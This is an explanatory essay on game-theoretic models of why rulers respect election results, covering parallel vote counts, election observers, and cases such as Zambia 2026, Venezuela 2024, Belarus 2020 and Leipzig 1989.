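Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of the office's value. If the parties are evenly matched in a fight, *q* is 0.5 and *p* has to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If one party commands the army and *q* is 0.95, *p* has to be between 0.76 and 0.96. That party expects 0.76 of the office's value from a fight, so it won't accept an even chance of winning elections. Its rival expects only 0.04 from a fight, so it would accept a 4 percent chance.

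So electoral odds have to track military odds. The interval is only as wide as the share that fighting destroys, and it moves up as *q* rises. A party that wins elections fairly often can still do better by fighting if it is much stronger militarily than it is at elections.

More destructive fighting widens the interval. If fighting destroyed half of the office's value, the party with the army would accept any *p* from 0.475 to 0.975, including an even chance. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski, 2005) gives a similar reason why democracy is fragile in poor countries and secure in rich ones. In its model, parties propose ways to redistribute income, see the election result, and then comply or fight for a dictatorship. In a rich country, they have too much to lose by fighting.

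(The interval assumes that a fight takes up the current term, so a party that has just lost gets nothing this term whatever it does. If a coup could put the loser in office at once, complying would look worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and evenly matched parties, the range would shrink to about 0.44 to 0.56.)

The parties in this model already know who would probably win a fight, so the vote count gives them no new information about that. It only determines who governs next. The margin could still matter as evidence about future elections. A party that loses 51–49 can expect to be back in office soon, while one that loses 80–20 may conclude that it will never win again and has little to gain by waiting. In Little and colleagues' model, a crushing defeat makes an incumbent more likely to leave. Here it could make the incumbent more likely to fight, unless the incumbent also takes the landslide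 as evidence that the fight would go badly.

Przeworski's 1999 essay gives some evidence that turnover helps democracies last. They lasted longest where the head of government changed more than once every five years but not more than once every two. Parliamentary democracies had an expected life of 72 years and presidential ones 21. He thinks the most likely reason for the gap is that presidents rarely lose. Of those who could run again and did, two-thirds won, and most presidents left only because of term limits. But it may be stability that makes turnover easier, and he found that income mattered far more than any other factor. A democracy's expected life was about eight years where income per person was below $1,000, and in his data no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976.

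### Why not toss a coin?

Fearon argues that a coin toss would work better than these elections. Suppose the party with the army has an even chance at the polls, so that democracy fails. Both parties would accept a coin weighted to let that party rule 86 percent of the time, because 86 percent is in the middle of the interval. If the parties dislike risk and can divide the benefits of office, they would be even better off without the coin. One of them could govern permanently and give the other 14 percent of the proceeds each year, knowing that the other would fight if the payments stopped.

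Przeworski replied in 1999, and again in 2005, that no agreement can cover everything a government might have to decide. Someone has to decide the rest, and a permanent ruler could use those decisions to weaken the other side until it was no longer worth paying. The parties therefore settle what they can in the agreement and take turns making the remaining decisions.

This explains why the parties need to take turns, but a coin toss could still decide whose turn it is. Fearon calls elections "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" as a randomizing device. The 2005 model also assumes that people without elections suffer from physical insecurity. Fearon replies that if this insecurity means dictators abuse their subjects and elected rulers don't, elections are really about accountability. If the insecurity is just something people dislike about dictatorship, the model explains democracy by assuming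 that people prefer it.

Przeworski's argument about flexing muscles may be his better answer. If voters are also the fighters, a party that gains supporters becomes stronger both at the polls and in a fight, so *p* changes with *q* without anyone renegotiating. A weighted coin would need a new weight whenever the balance of force changed, and the parties might disagree about what it should be. But this defense relies again on Londregan and Vindigni's assumption that votes measure strength, and it fails when one side's strength comes from something other than its number of supporters. When *q* is 1, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.

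### When the losing faction has the army

The army poses a harder problem in Fearon's 2011 article. If the governing party commands the army and is voted out, it may prefer fighting to leaving office. The winners could offer the losers money or protected jobs to leave peacefully, but the losers may not believe the promise, because the winners have less reason to keep it once they are in government.

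A party system in which today's losers may win later can solve this problem, because their prospect of returning to office doesn't depend on the winners' generosity. But it also weakens electoral control, because losing an election is less of a punishment for governing badly if the ruler will probably be back.

The nine citizens from Fearon's working paper can illustrate the trade-off. They collected 90 of the 100 in revenue each year and left the ruler 10, just enough to deter theft. Suppose a defeated ruler has the army's support and thinks a fight is worth 20. A prospect of return worth at least 20 would persuade that ruler to leave. But a thief can now expect 120 in all, so an honest ruler has to keep 12 a year and the citizens get 88. The stronger the army's hold, the better the prospect of return has to be, and the less the citizens can demand. (The 20 is an invented figure, and Fearon's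 own model of parties is different.)

### Elections among insiders

Some countries hold competitive elections but have a harassed press, weak courts and few limits on the executive. In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015) doubt that the threat of popular revolt keeps elections going there, because citizens strong enough to remove a leader who ignores a result should be able to get more from the government in other ways too. Fearon can answer that citizens find it easier to unite over a canceled election than over a harassed newspaper. But in his models the vote also makes rulers share the revenue, so the models don't easily explain lasting elections that bring citizens almost nothing.

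In Bidner and colleagues' model, citizens vote but can't threaten anyone. The leader fears only an insider, another member of the elite who could attempt a coup. Each year, office brings the leader patronage, such as money and contracts, which the leader can share, as well as prestige and power, which stay with the leader. The leader offers the insider some patronage, and the insider accepts it or attempts a coup. A coup kills the insider if it fails and the leader if it succeeds. If there is no coup, an election follows, and a leader who loses decides whether to step down and become the insider.

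Putting illustrative numbers into Bidner and colleagues' equations shows how this can work. Office is worth 100 a year, of which 10 is patronage. A coup succeeds half the time, the incumbent wins 80 percent of elections, and each rival has a 10 percent chance of dying of other causes every year. If leaders always respect the results, being the leader is worth about 609 over a lifetime and being the insider 391. A coup is worth only 274 to the insider, who therefore waits for an election without needing a bribe.

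If the leader loses and stays, voters suspect the leader of being what Bidner and colleagues call a totalitarian, someone who will never give up power and whose purges may include ordinary people. They vote against the leader from then on. The leader therefore won't honor any future election, and the insider can take power only by a coup. Keeping the insider loyal would take about 17 a year, but the leader has only 10 to give. The insider attempts a coup every year, and the leader's remaining time in office is worth about 182. Stepping down is worth 391, so the leader steps down.

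A coin toss wouldn't work here. A leader who lost the toss could stay, then offer to forget the matter and toss again next year as usual. The insider would accept, because accepting yields 391 and attempting a coup yields 274. Knowing this, no leader would ever step down after losing a toss. With elections, the same offer is worthless, because voters would be sure to reject a leader who had ignored one result, and that leader would have every reason to ignore the next result too. This is an answer to Fearon's question of what elections add to a coin toss, and it relies on voters who have no power and only a very slight dislike of totalitarians.

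Oddly, the model implies that a smaller incumbent advantage can make a defeated leader more likely to stay in office. If the incumbent won only half of the elections, office would be easier to lose and less worth risking one's life for. About 6.5 a year would then keep the insider loyal, so a defeated leader with 10 to spend would stay. With these numbers, leaders respect elections only if incumbents win between about 66 and 94 percent of the time. Bidner and colleagues contrast this with Fearon's 2011 article, in which elections hold more easily when incumbents have less of an advantage, because a leader who steps down then has a better chance of returning.

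Oil can also end elections in this model. If patronage rose from 10 to 20 out of the 100, a defeated leader could pay the insider 17 a year and stay safely in office. Bidner and colleagues note that this fits the well-known tendency of resource wealth to favor autocracy, though other theories predict it too.

The theory requires an insider who could plausibly overthrow the leader. In the example, no leader would step down if coups succeeded less than about 12 percent of the time. A leader whose guards no insider could turn wouldn't step down either. Voters also have to find out that the leader ignored a result, and somebody has to count their next votes honestly. Neither is certain in a country with a harassed press, where the theory is meant to apply.

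### How much do weak democracies tell us?

Bidner and colleagues collected evidence that such regimes are common and last for some time. They used Polity IV, a dataset that scores countries on several features of democracy, and an existing list of 122 transitions to democracy between 1960 and 2010. Scores for competitive elections jumped at the transition. Scores for ordinary people's influence on politics rose only about two-fifths as much and took about 15 years to catch up. Income inequality didn't fall.

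From one year to the next, a country with competitive elections but little popular influence had a 92 percent chance of staying that way. These spells lasted nine years on average, compared with 24 for fuller democracies. A country that left this state was about twice as likely to stop holding competitive elections as to become a full democracy. Bidner and colleagues cite a count showing that 9 of 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had competitive elections in 1985–89 and 38 had them in the following five years, when 11 incumbents lost office through them.

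This makes it hard to argue that leaders hold elections only where citizens are strong, but it doesn't show that the losers leave because they fear a coup. Bidner and colleagues also report that protests, strikes and revolts were only slightly more common before transitions than after, and take this as a sign that popular pressure isn't the main cause. But a ruler who expects a revolt and gives way in time never faces one, so Fearon's theory doesn't require much unrest either. Coups didn't become noticeably more or less common around transitions, which is just as hard to interpret.

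### A military whose threat fades

In Bidner and colleagues' model, the insider is as dangerous after leaving office as before, but a military that hands over the government usually becomes less dangerous. Its officers lose control of budgets and appointments, and a coup becomes harder every year. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, ask why a military would agree to this. Such handovers are not rare. By one count, the outgoing regime wrote the constitution in 39 of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945.

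Fearon and Francois argue that after the handover, a new government can offer the officers just enough to prevent a coup, and less each year as the threat fades. A constitution that gives the officers a veto won't stop this, because the new government can declare the document illegitimate. They conclude that the officers need direct control of some sources of income, which the government could take only by starting a fight. Suppose military rule is worth 80 a year to the officers. They won't give it up for promises if their threat of a coup will soon be worth only 10, but they might if they can keep mines and companies that will bring in 90 once sanctions end and foreign investors arrive.

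Myanmar's generals did something like this. Their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of parliament for the military, enough to block amendments, and barred the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency. Her party won three-quarters of the other seats in 2015 and promptly created a post for her, State Counsellor, that ranked above the president. The generals signalled that a coup was possible, but gave way. They still controlled much of the civil service, two large conglomerates and the jade trade, which one estimate valued at $31 billion in 2014, about half of official GDP.

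In the model, such an arrangement ends in one of two ways. If the military's threat fades slowly, the elected government gradually takes over and democracy consolidates. If a public event makes it clear that this is about to happen, the military may stage a coup while it still can. Myanmar's 2020 election could have been such an event. The generals may have expected their own party to recover, but Aung San Suu Kyi's party won an even larger share of the vote than before, including in military strongholds. The military seized power on the day the new parliament was due to meet, claiming fraud but never producing evidence of it.

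If the generals read the result this way, a clear and honest count helped cause the coup. The landslide also correctly signaled that a coup would meet resistance. A civil disobedience movement spread across the country and turned into a civil war. By the time the regime held elections in December 2025 and January 2026, with opposition parties banned, it controlled less than half of Myanmar.

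## How observers and parallel counts make fraud common knowledge

Myanmar's generals claimed fraud after losing the 2020 election, and governments that really have rigged an election usually deny it. Most citizens can't check either claim. This is a problem for every model that treats a vote count as a signal, because citizens who disagree about whether the count is accurate can't use it to coordinate.

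In the ten-citizen country, suppose seven people vote against the ruler but the clerk announces that only four did. Each of the seven opponents learns the real result from a different cousin at the town hall. Six marchers would still bring down the ruler, so an opponent who marches needs at least five of the other six to march too, but doesn't know which of them have heard. Suppose each opponent puts the chance that any other opponent has heard at 80 percent, independently of the rest. Even if everyone who has heard would march, the chance of getting at least five is about 65.5 percent. A successful march is worth 1 and a failed one −2, so marching is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. All seven therefore stay home, even though each of them knows the count is false.

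If each opponent were 90 percent sure that each of the others had heard, the chance of getting at least five would rise to about 89 percent, which is more than enough. But each opponent also has to believe that the others are that confident. One who thinks the others are only 80 percent sure about one another expects them to stay home, and so stays home too. Private suspicion of fraud therefore isn't common knowledge, even when everybody has it.

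An observer who reads out the real count in the square can remove all these doubts at once, if people trust the observer and expect their neighbors to as well.

### Estimating the result from a sample

A typical international election observation mission sends out small teams that each visit perhaps ten or twenty polling stations on election day, and publishes its judgment of the whole election afterward. In a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count, observers record the counts at a random sample of polling stations to produce an independent estimate of the result.

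The Christian Churches Monitoring Group, a nonpartisan coalition in Zambia, used this method to check the presidential election of August 13, 2026, in which President Hakainde Hichilema won a second term. CCMG (2026) drew a sample of 1,500 polling stations from the official list of 13,529. The sample covered every district and constituency, and each province's share of the sample matched its share of all stations. Lusaka, with 13.1 percent of all stations, had 196 of the 1,500.

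CCMG's observers reached their stations at 5:30 in the morning and stayed until officials had counted the ballots and posted the result. They didn't count ballots or ask people how they had voted. They sent the posted figures to CCMG, which combined them into a national estimate and published it beside the official result. For the 2016 election, they sent their reports as coded text messages (CCMG 2016).

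The accuracy of such an estimate depends mostly on how many stations are in the sample and how much they differ. Suppose observers report from 1,000 randomly chosen stations of equal size, and the incumbent's vote share has a standard deviation of 15 points across stations. The standard error of the average is

15/√1,000 ≈ 0.47 points.

The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.9 points. If the incumbent averages 46 percent in the sample, an official result of 52 percent is almost certainly not an honest sum of the posted counts.

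The number of stations matters much more than the number of voters, because people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike. A sample of 1,000 stations with 300 voters each would cover 300,000 people. A random sample of 300,000 individuals would have a margin of error of less than 0.2 points. CCMG sampled more than 1,000 stations, but its margin for Hichilema's share was 1.7 points. In a simple random sample of stations, that margin would imply that his share had a standard deviation of about 33 points across stations. This is believable because some of the sampled stations gave him nearly every vote.

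A parallel count can miss a fraud smaller than its margin of error. In a close race with five million voters, officials could add about 90,000 votes for one candidate and raise that candidate's share by only 0.9 points.

Organizers also need to keep the sample secret from officials, who could otherwise falsify the posted counts at the sampled stations until the estimate matched the result they planned to announce. Altering results only at other stations wouldn't help them, because it would raise the official total but not the estimate.

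### Zambia in 1991 and 2026

According to CCMG, Zambia's first parallel count was in 1991. Kenneth Kaunda, president since independence in 1964, lost that election by about three to one and left office. A small sample is enough to confirm such a lopsided result. With the example's standard deviation of 15 points, 100 stations would give a margin of error of about 3 points. But Kaunda might have left after a defeat of that size even without an independent count.

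In 2026, the parallel count supported neither side's story completely.

| | CCMG's estimate | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% ± 0.6 | 57.2% |
| Hakainde Hichilema | 56.0% ± 1.7 | 60.5% |
| Brian Mundubile | 42.3% ± 1.7 | 37.9% |

All three official figures are outside the estimated ranges. CCMG received results from all but nine of the 1,500 stations, and even if every vote at those nine had gone to one candidate, the estimate would have moved by less than half a percentage point.

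The difference in turnout is about 330,000 ballots. Adding that many votes for Hichilema would raise his share from 56 to about 59 percent. The remaining gap of about 1.6 points is small enough to be sampling error.

CCMG traced the problem to 30 of the 226 constituencies. Turnout there rose by an average of 6 percentage points from the 2021 election, while it fell by an average of 15 points in the other 196. In one of the 30, Lusangazi Central, CCMG estimated that Mundubile's party had won 64 percent of the vote and Hichilema's 33 percent, each with a margin of error of 9 points. In the official result, Mundubile's party received 46 percent and Hichilema's 51 percent.

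Observers also obtained the tally center's record of each station's result for four constituencies, which included 24 of the sampled stations. At 10 of the 24, the record gave Hichilema more votes than officials had posted at the station, by an average of 178. At Lumpuma Primary School, for example, his 186 votes had become 486. His opponents' figures at these ten stations hadn't changed.

Mongu Central, one of the four, shows that the sample can be useful even where the sampled stations show no fraud. All nine sampled stations there matched the tally center's record exactly. Yet official turnout in the constituency was almost 90 percent, while CCMG estimated 56 percent, with a margin of error of 5 points. The extra votes presumably came from stations outside the sample. The comparison can't show whether officials altered the totals from those stations or people stuffed ballot boxes where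 no CCMG observer was watching.

Observers can miss this kind of fraud if they aren't in the building where it happens. The European Union's mission had observers at 64 of the 226 centers where officials added up the results (EU EOM, 2026). A parallel count doesn't need anyone at those centers, because it compares the posted results with the final total.

CCMG concluded that someone had added votes in the 30 constituencies, but that Hichilema had still won more than half the vote. Fides' *Church-backed parallel vote count confirms Hichilema's victory, but irregularities and tensions remain* (2026) reported that Mundubile rejected the victory. The government denied that the total was inflated, according to The Standard's *Zambia to swear in Hichilema after disputed vote* (2026).

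If Zambians use the legal threshold of 50 percent to decide when to resist, CCMG's findings gave them no reason to remove Hichilema, even if they all believed that officials had added votes. But fear could also have kept people at home. In a raid the day after the vote, security forces arrested 11 members of Mundubile's camp and killed a former cabinet minister, and Mundubile went into hiding. The courts closed on the last day for challenging the result.

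### What posted results leave out

A parallel count detects changes that officials make after they post the results. If officials stuffed 50 false ballots into every box before the count, observers would copy down the false totals and their estimate would match them. An observer who sees the stuffing can report it, but the estimate doesn't correct for it.

Intimidation and bans on candidates don't show up in the estimate either, because they change how people vote, not how officials add up the votes. The Standard reported allegations of intimidation, pro-government bias and restrictions on the opposition in Zambia. CCMG's 56 percent is an estimate of what officials counted under those conditions, and Hichilema might have got less in a freer election.

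Another safeguard is to publish the result form from every polling station. CCMG called on the electoral commission to publish images of all 13,529 forms. Anyone could then add them up, and party agents could compare each one with what they had seen at the station. A full set of forms has no sampling error, so it can settle a race that is too close for a parallel count. With CCMG's margin of error, for example, a parallel count could not have confirmed a 50.5 percent victory. A full set can also settle local races, for which a national sample includes only a handful of stations.

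But a government that has altered the totals has a reason to withhold the forms or publish forged ones. A parallel count needs the government only to let observers watch the count and see the posted result. Observers can lose even that access locally, as in Kalomo Central, where supporters of the governing party chased observers and party agents away from two polling stations before the count.

### Why a ruler might want a credible count

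Unlike a canceled election, a few thousand extra votes in scattered constituencies may not give citizens a common moment to act. In the 2011 article, Fearon finds that such subtle fraud can undermine the threat of coordinated opposition that keeps elections going.

A church or a trade union might restore some of that threat by announcing how discontented people are, even if it doesn't count ballots. The ruler may then prefer fair elections to the occasional rebellions of Fearon's "accountable autocratic" equilibrium.

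This contradicts the usual assumption that only the opposition wants honest elections. It also gives the ruler a reason to want observers, since a commitment to hold fair elections is worth little if nobody can tell whether the ruler kept it. But the argument works only if such organizations already exist and can speak freely. A ruler who can easily silence them may prefer to do that.

### Adding a fraud report to the vote

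In an extension of their model, Little and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone knows how much fraud there was. Citizens know only how much to expect on average, and then see a report that equals the true amount plus some error. The report represents any public evidence of fraud, including observers' statements, news stories, videos and parallel counts.

The report makes the election more informative. In the formula for *τ*, *P* is now the sum of the precisions of the prior belief, the result and the report. In the earlier example, *b*/*k* was 0.25 and the noisy election had a bound of 0.23, slightly too low for two equilibria. A report with a precision of just 0.5 raises the bound above 0.25. A report with a precision of 8 makes the noisy election as informative as the precise one. If that report shows as much fraud as people expected, citizens can enforce any threshold from 40 to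 60 percent, including the legal one.

Suppose instead that the government announces 55 percent for the incumbent, and this precise report finds 10 points more fraud than people expected. Citizens discount the report slightly because it might be wrong, so they respond as they would to a result of about 46 percent. At that level, the large protest and the small one are both equilibria. A majority rule favors the large protest if people apply it to the corrected figure, and the small one if they apply it to the official figure.

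An incumbent in this position therefore has good reason to insist that only the electoral commission can say who won, even if nobody believes its number. Citizens who agree on the corrected figure may still fail to remove the incumbent, as happened after independent counts in Belarus in 2020 and Venezuela in 2024.

When there is only one equilibrium, the model predicts more protest as reported fraud increases. Little and colleagues point out that this doesn't depend on citizens being angry about cheating. For a given official result, more fraud means fewer people really support the incumbent, so anyone thinking of protesting can expect more people to join. In reality, people are probably angry too, which would strengthen the effect.

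The model also suggests that a report matters most in a close election. If the incumbent is hugely popular, a large protest is unlikely even after substantial fraud. Little and colleagues note that the political scientist Arturas Rozenas found this pattern in data, where reports of fraud had a larger effect on protest when the margin of victory was small.

### Losers who always cry fraud

A challenger who lost fairly can also claim the election was stolen. Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov argue in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014) that credible observers make it easier for citizens to coordinate against real fraud and harder for sore losers to gain support with false claims.

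Suppose fraud happens in half of elections and the loser always alleges it. Citizens then learn nothing from the allegation and still put the chance of fraud at 50 percent. If observers are right 90 percent of the time, whether or not there was fraud, the chance rises to 90 percent after they report fraud and falls to 10 percent after they call the election clean. The same observers can therefore help bring down a cheating incumbent and protect an honest one.

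This requires observers who are willing to criticize the government. Observers sometimes approve flawed elections, and a government that plans to cheat can invite them hoping for their approval. Suppose a lenient mission approves nine out of ten clean elections but criticizes only half of the rigged ones. Its approval lowers the estimated chance of fraud only from 50 to 36 percent. Its criticism raises the estimate to 83 percent, because the mission rarely criticizes a clean election. So criticism from a lenient mission can do the government a lot of damage, even though its approval is weak evidence.

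Suppose the stricter mission reports fraud and the lenient one approves the same election. A citizen who knows which mission is stricter still puts the chance of fraud at 83 percent, if the two missions' errors are independent. But that citizen may not know whether their neighbors can tell the missions apart. A government can therefore use a friendly mission to make coordination harder without persuading well-informed people that the election was clean.

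Some partisans will reject any count that goes against them. In the ten-citizen country, the seven opponents can march successfully even if the three people who like the ruler go on believing the clerk. Such partisans are a bigger problem for Fearon's theory, which relies on the ruler's own voters to help enforce a narrow defeat.

### Do observers affect protest?

Hyde and Marinov tested their argument with data on elections and the protests that followed. Little and colleagues cite those results as consistent with the prediction that reports of more fraud lead to more protest.

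Such comparisons can't easily show how much the reports themselves matter. Observers are more likely to criticize elections with worse fraud, and people may be reacting to fraud they saw for themselves. Governments also choose when to invite observers. In Hyde and Marinov's data for 1990 to 2006, international observers attended 161 of the 215 elections outside established democracies that replaced the leader or governing party. Their presence may have helped the opposition, but governments may also have been more likely to invite them when the race was already competitive.

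Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland tested a broader claim about public information, measuring transparency by how much economic data governments report to the World Bank. Autocracies that report more tend to face more mass protest, while democracies that report more are less likely to collapse. They argue that better information helps people under a dictator see that others are dissatisfied too, and helps voters in a democracy replace bad governments at the polls, which gives them less reason to turn against elections.

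This fits the idea that public information makes coordination easier, but economic statistics aren't evidence of fraud. A democracy that publishes them may also have more capable officials and other strengths that help it survive.

### Cheating while someone is watching

Evidence on whether observers deter fraud is stronger. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which Robert Kocharian was the incumbent and observers and journalists documented widespread fraud. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) gave each observer team a list of polling stations to visit. The staff who made the lists knew little about the stations beyond their locations, so Hyde treats the assignment as close to random.

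In the first round, Kocharian averaged about 54 percent in stations without international observers and about 48 percent in stations with them, a gap of 5.8 points. Observers visited 42 percent of stations, so Hyde estimates that they lowered his national vote share by 42 percent of 5.8, or 2.44 points. Kocharian officially received 49.48 percent and needed 50 percent to avoid a runoff. Without observers he might have received almost 52 percent, so the observers may have forced the second round, which he won.

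The observers went to about 70 percent of the stations in Yerevan, the capital, but only 26 percent in the region of Shirak. If Kocharian was less popular in the capital, this difference in coverage could have produced part of the gap. But when Hyde controlled for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from, the gap was still 5.5 points. The effect of first-round visits also seemed to last into the runoff. Among stations without observers in the runoff, Kocharian did about 4 points worse where observers had been in the first round.

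*Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* cautions that the gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence and not a sign of fraud. Something like this may have happened in Indonesia in 2004, when Hyde worked with the Carter Center to assign observers at random. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, got more votes where observers went, even though nobody had accused her government of cheating. Hyde attributes this to polling officials following the rules more closely when observers were there. In Armenia, the documented ballot stuffing makes fraud the more likely explanation.

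A more serious problem is that the 5.8-point gap could have appeared even if observers had no effect on Kocharian's national total. If officials had moved all of the deterred fraud to stations without observers, he would have gained there the votes he lost at observed stations. Observers don't announce their routes in advance, which makes it harder to move fraud on election day, but the comparison can't rule it out.

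Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, tested a method closer to a parallel count during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Researchers photographed the tally sheets at 471 polling centers and compared them with the figures for the same centers after officials had added up the results. The two should be identical in a clean election. The researchers announced the photography at only some of the centers.

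The announcement reduced votes for candidates connected to election officials by about 25 percent. It also reduced theft of and damage to election materials, which can be a way to hide altered totals. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports a fall of 10.8 percentage points from a base of 19 percent. People living near centers with the announcement were 3.6 percentage points more likely to say they would use the police to settle disputes.

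Callen and Long's experiment didn't depend on citizens coordinating, because the officials changed their behavior before anyone could protest. They may have feared prosecution, or a candidate's anger if the fraud came out. Both experiments therefore give more direct evidence that observation deters fraud than that it helps citizens act together.

Candidates may also switch to other ways of cheating when observers block one. According to a Slate article that The American Prospect quotes, this happened in Afghanistan. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argue that some governments now rely more on manipulation before election day, which observers are less likely to criticize, and that many of these tactics harm governance more than ballot stuffing did. One of their examples is Armenia after the OSCE condemned the 2003 election.

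## Whether the number of resisters decides who holds power

A ruler has little reason to fear an honest count unless voters could do something if the result were ignored. Londregan and Vindigni assume that the larger side is more likely to win a fight. Fearon assumes that some fixed number of protesters brings down any ruler, and in Little and colleagues' model each additional protester harms the incumbent by the same amount. Governments have survived enormous crowds and fallen to smaller ones, so these assumptions need checking.

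Large numbers of people can remove a ruler by defeating the police and the army. They can also win without fighting if soldiers and police refuse to obey orders. Or they can stop working, paying taxes and obeying officials until governing the country is no longer worthwhile for the ruler.

A vote tally is better evidence about some of these than others. It is only a rough guide to who would win a fight. The success of a campaign to make the country ungovernable depends on who joins it. Each person's vote counts the same, but a few thousand oil workers can do a government more damage than a million pensioners.

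The tally may matter most to soldiers. They come from the same towns as the voters, so a soldier who learns that two-thirds of the country voted against the government can guess that many people in his own unit did too. He has a smaller version of the ten citizens' problem, since refusing an order is fairly safe if the whole company refuses and very dangerous if he is alone. (A force of machines would have no such soldiers in it.)

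### Defeats that almost everyone knew about

Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024 left unusually good evidence of the true result. Shortly after midnight, the electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won by 51.2 percent to Edmundo González's 44.2 percent. It never published results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack, for which it gave no evidence, according to The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). But the voting machines printed paper records of their totals, and opposition poll watchers collected these from 81.7 percent of the stations and put them online.

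The records gave González 7,119,768 votes (67 percent) and Maduro 3,225,819 (30 percent), according to Transparencia Electoral's *Preliminary Report Venezuela 28J 2024* (2024). The missing stations could hardly have reversed this result, because González led by about 3.9 million votes and those stations held only about 2.4 million if they were about as large as the others.

The government had the same information. CBS News reported that Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's observers, told diplomats that the governing party's poll watchers had collected the same records. AP (2024) quoted a Carter Center expert as saying that the party and others "know the truth."

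Hundreds of protests broke out over the next two days, some in poor neighborhoods that had long supported the government. About two dozen people died, and Maduro said more than 2,000 had been arrested. The military command stayed loyal to him. González went into exile in September, and Maduro began a new term in January.

Doubts about the count can't explain why Maduro stayed in power. In Little and colleagues' model, a defeat this heavy should produce a large protest whatever the law requires, unless protesting has become very dangerous for everyone who joins. That may have happened in Venezuela, where the police arrested many people at home after the marches, when a large crowd could no longer protect them.

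United States forces, not Venezuelan crowds, removed Maduro from power. They seized him on January 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Machado Calls for 2027 Vote, Questions Transparency of Venezuela Oil Deal* (2026). His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president instead of González, who had won the vote. The stolen election may have made it easier for the United States to act, but an outside army could also have removed Maduro if he had won honestly.

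Belarus had larger crowds than Venezuela and a less complete independent count. Officials gave Alexander Lukashenko about 80 percent of the vote in August 2020 and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, about 10 percent. The independent platform Golos collected photographs of official result sheets from roughly 1,300 of the 5,800 polling stations. Those sheets alone gave Tsikhanouskaya about 470,000 votes, four-fifths of her official national total. This was enough to show that the official total was false, but because the stations weren't a random sample, it couldn't establish her true share nearly as well as the Venezuelan records established González's.

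At least 100,000 people marched in Minsk on several Sundays, in a country of about 9.4 million. The police detained nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them. People tried to get the forces to refuse orders and to make the country harder to govern. Some officers resigned and workers at state factories went on strike, but the riot police and the army stayed loyal, and the strikes faded. In late August, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had set up a police reserve to help Lukashenko if necessary. A Belarusian officer who thought of refusing therefore had to consider whether Russians would replace him, as well as whether his colleagues would refuse too.

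In the later version of Little and colleagues' model, an incumbent who at first refuses to leave can still step down after seeing how many people protest. Lukashenko saw some of the largest protests in Belarus's history and was still in office five years later. The model can explain this if the protests did him little harm, but then their size mattered less than whatever limited the harm.

Cameroon's October 2025 election is a more recent but less certain case. Officials declared that Paul Biya, the 92-year-old president, had won with about 54 percent of the vote. His challenger, Issa Tchiroma Bakary, published his own tallies, which gave him about 55 percent. The security forces killed dozens of people in the protests that followed, and Biya stayed in power. No outside observer checked Tchiroma's tallies, whereas the Carter Center checked the ones in Venezuela. Many Cameroonians could reasonably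 have been unsure who had won, so weak coordination is a more plausible explanation here than in Venezuela.

In the first round of Algeria's parliamentary election in December 1991, the Islamic Salvation Front won 188 of the 231 seats decided and needed 28 more for a majority. In January the army's generals pushed out the president and canceled the second round. The party's supporters resisted, and the civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more, but the army kept control.

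The vote count seems to have been accurate enough, and it gave the generals several weeks' warning of a defeat. It may also have encouraged them a little. The Front had about 3.3 million votes, from roughly a quarter of registered voters, so the generals could have expected most Algerians to stay out of a fight. Even a reliable signal of serious resistance won't deter an army that expects to win and is willing to accept the losses.

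### The night the police stood aside in Leipzig

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population. On October 8, 1989, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and its security minister, Erich Mielke, ordered mass arrests under a state of emergency. The Stasi's local offices ignored the order, according to *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024). The next evening about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting there didn't attack them. Honecker lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened in November.

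No vote had shown that most East Germans wanted the government gone. In the local elections that May, officials reported that nearly 99 percent of voters had approved the official candidates. Opposition groups that watched the counts at some polling stations found more votes against than officials admitted, but still a minority. The East German government fell when its forces stood aside from crowds whose public support was unknown, whereas Maduro's forces stayed loyal despite a known opposition vote of 67 percent.

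The size of the Leipzig crowd still mattered. Nobody could have arrested 70,000 people quietly, and an officer who gave the order to shoot would have had to live with the deaths. But Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, so the East German government lacked the kind of outside help that Lukashenko could count on. One can't tell from a single case whether the size of the crowd or the lack of Soviet help did more to change the officers' minds.

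### Which armies change sides

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), by the political scientist Jack Paine, examines what officers gain by changing sides. A ruler needs an army strong enough to put down an uprising, but such an army can also stage a coup. An older argument held that a ruler who greatly fears the public will accept that risk and build a competent army. Paine adds that officers can also be disloyal by refusing to defend the ruler and letting the crowd take over.

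Whether they do depends on how they expect to live under the next government. A professional army, with regular promotions and recruits from the whole country, can expect to keep its barracks and pensions, while a personalist army, commanded by the ruler's relatives and friends, can expect dismissals and trials.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the older argument. Suppose officers get 5 if they fight for the ruler and win, and 0 if they fight and lose. Officers in a professional army get 3 from the new government if they stand aside, so they fight only if their chance of winning is at least 60 percent. Officers in a personalist army get only 0.5 if they stand aside, so they fight if their chance is above 10 percent. If a crowd forms that the professional army has a 50 percent chance of beating and the personalist army a 30 percent chance, the professional army stands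 aside and the ruler falls, while the personalist army fights and the ruler has a 30 percent chance of surviving.

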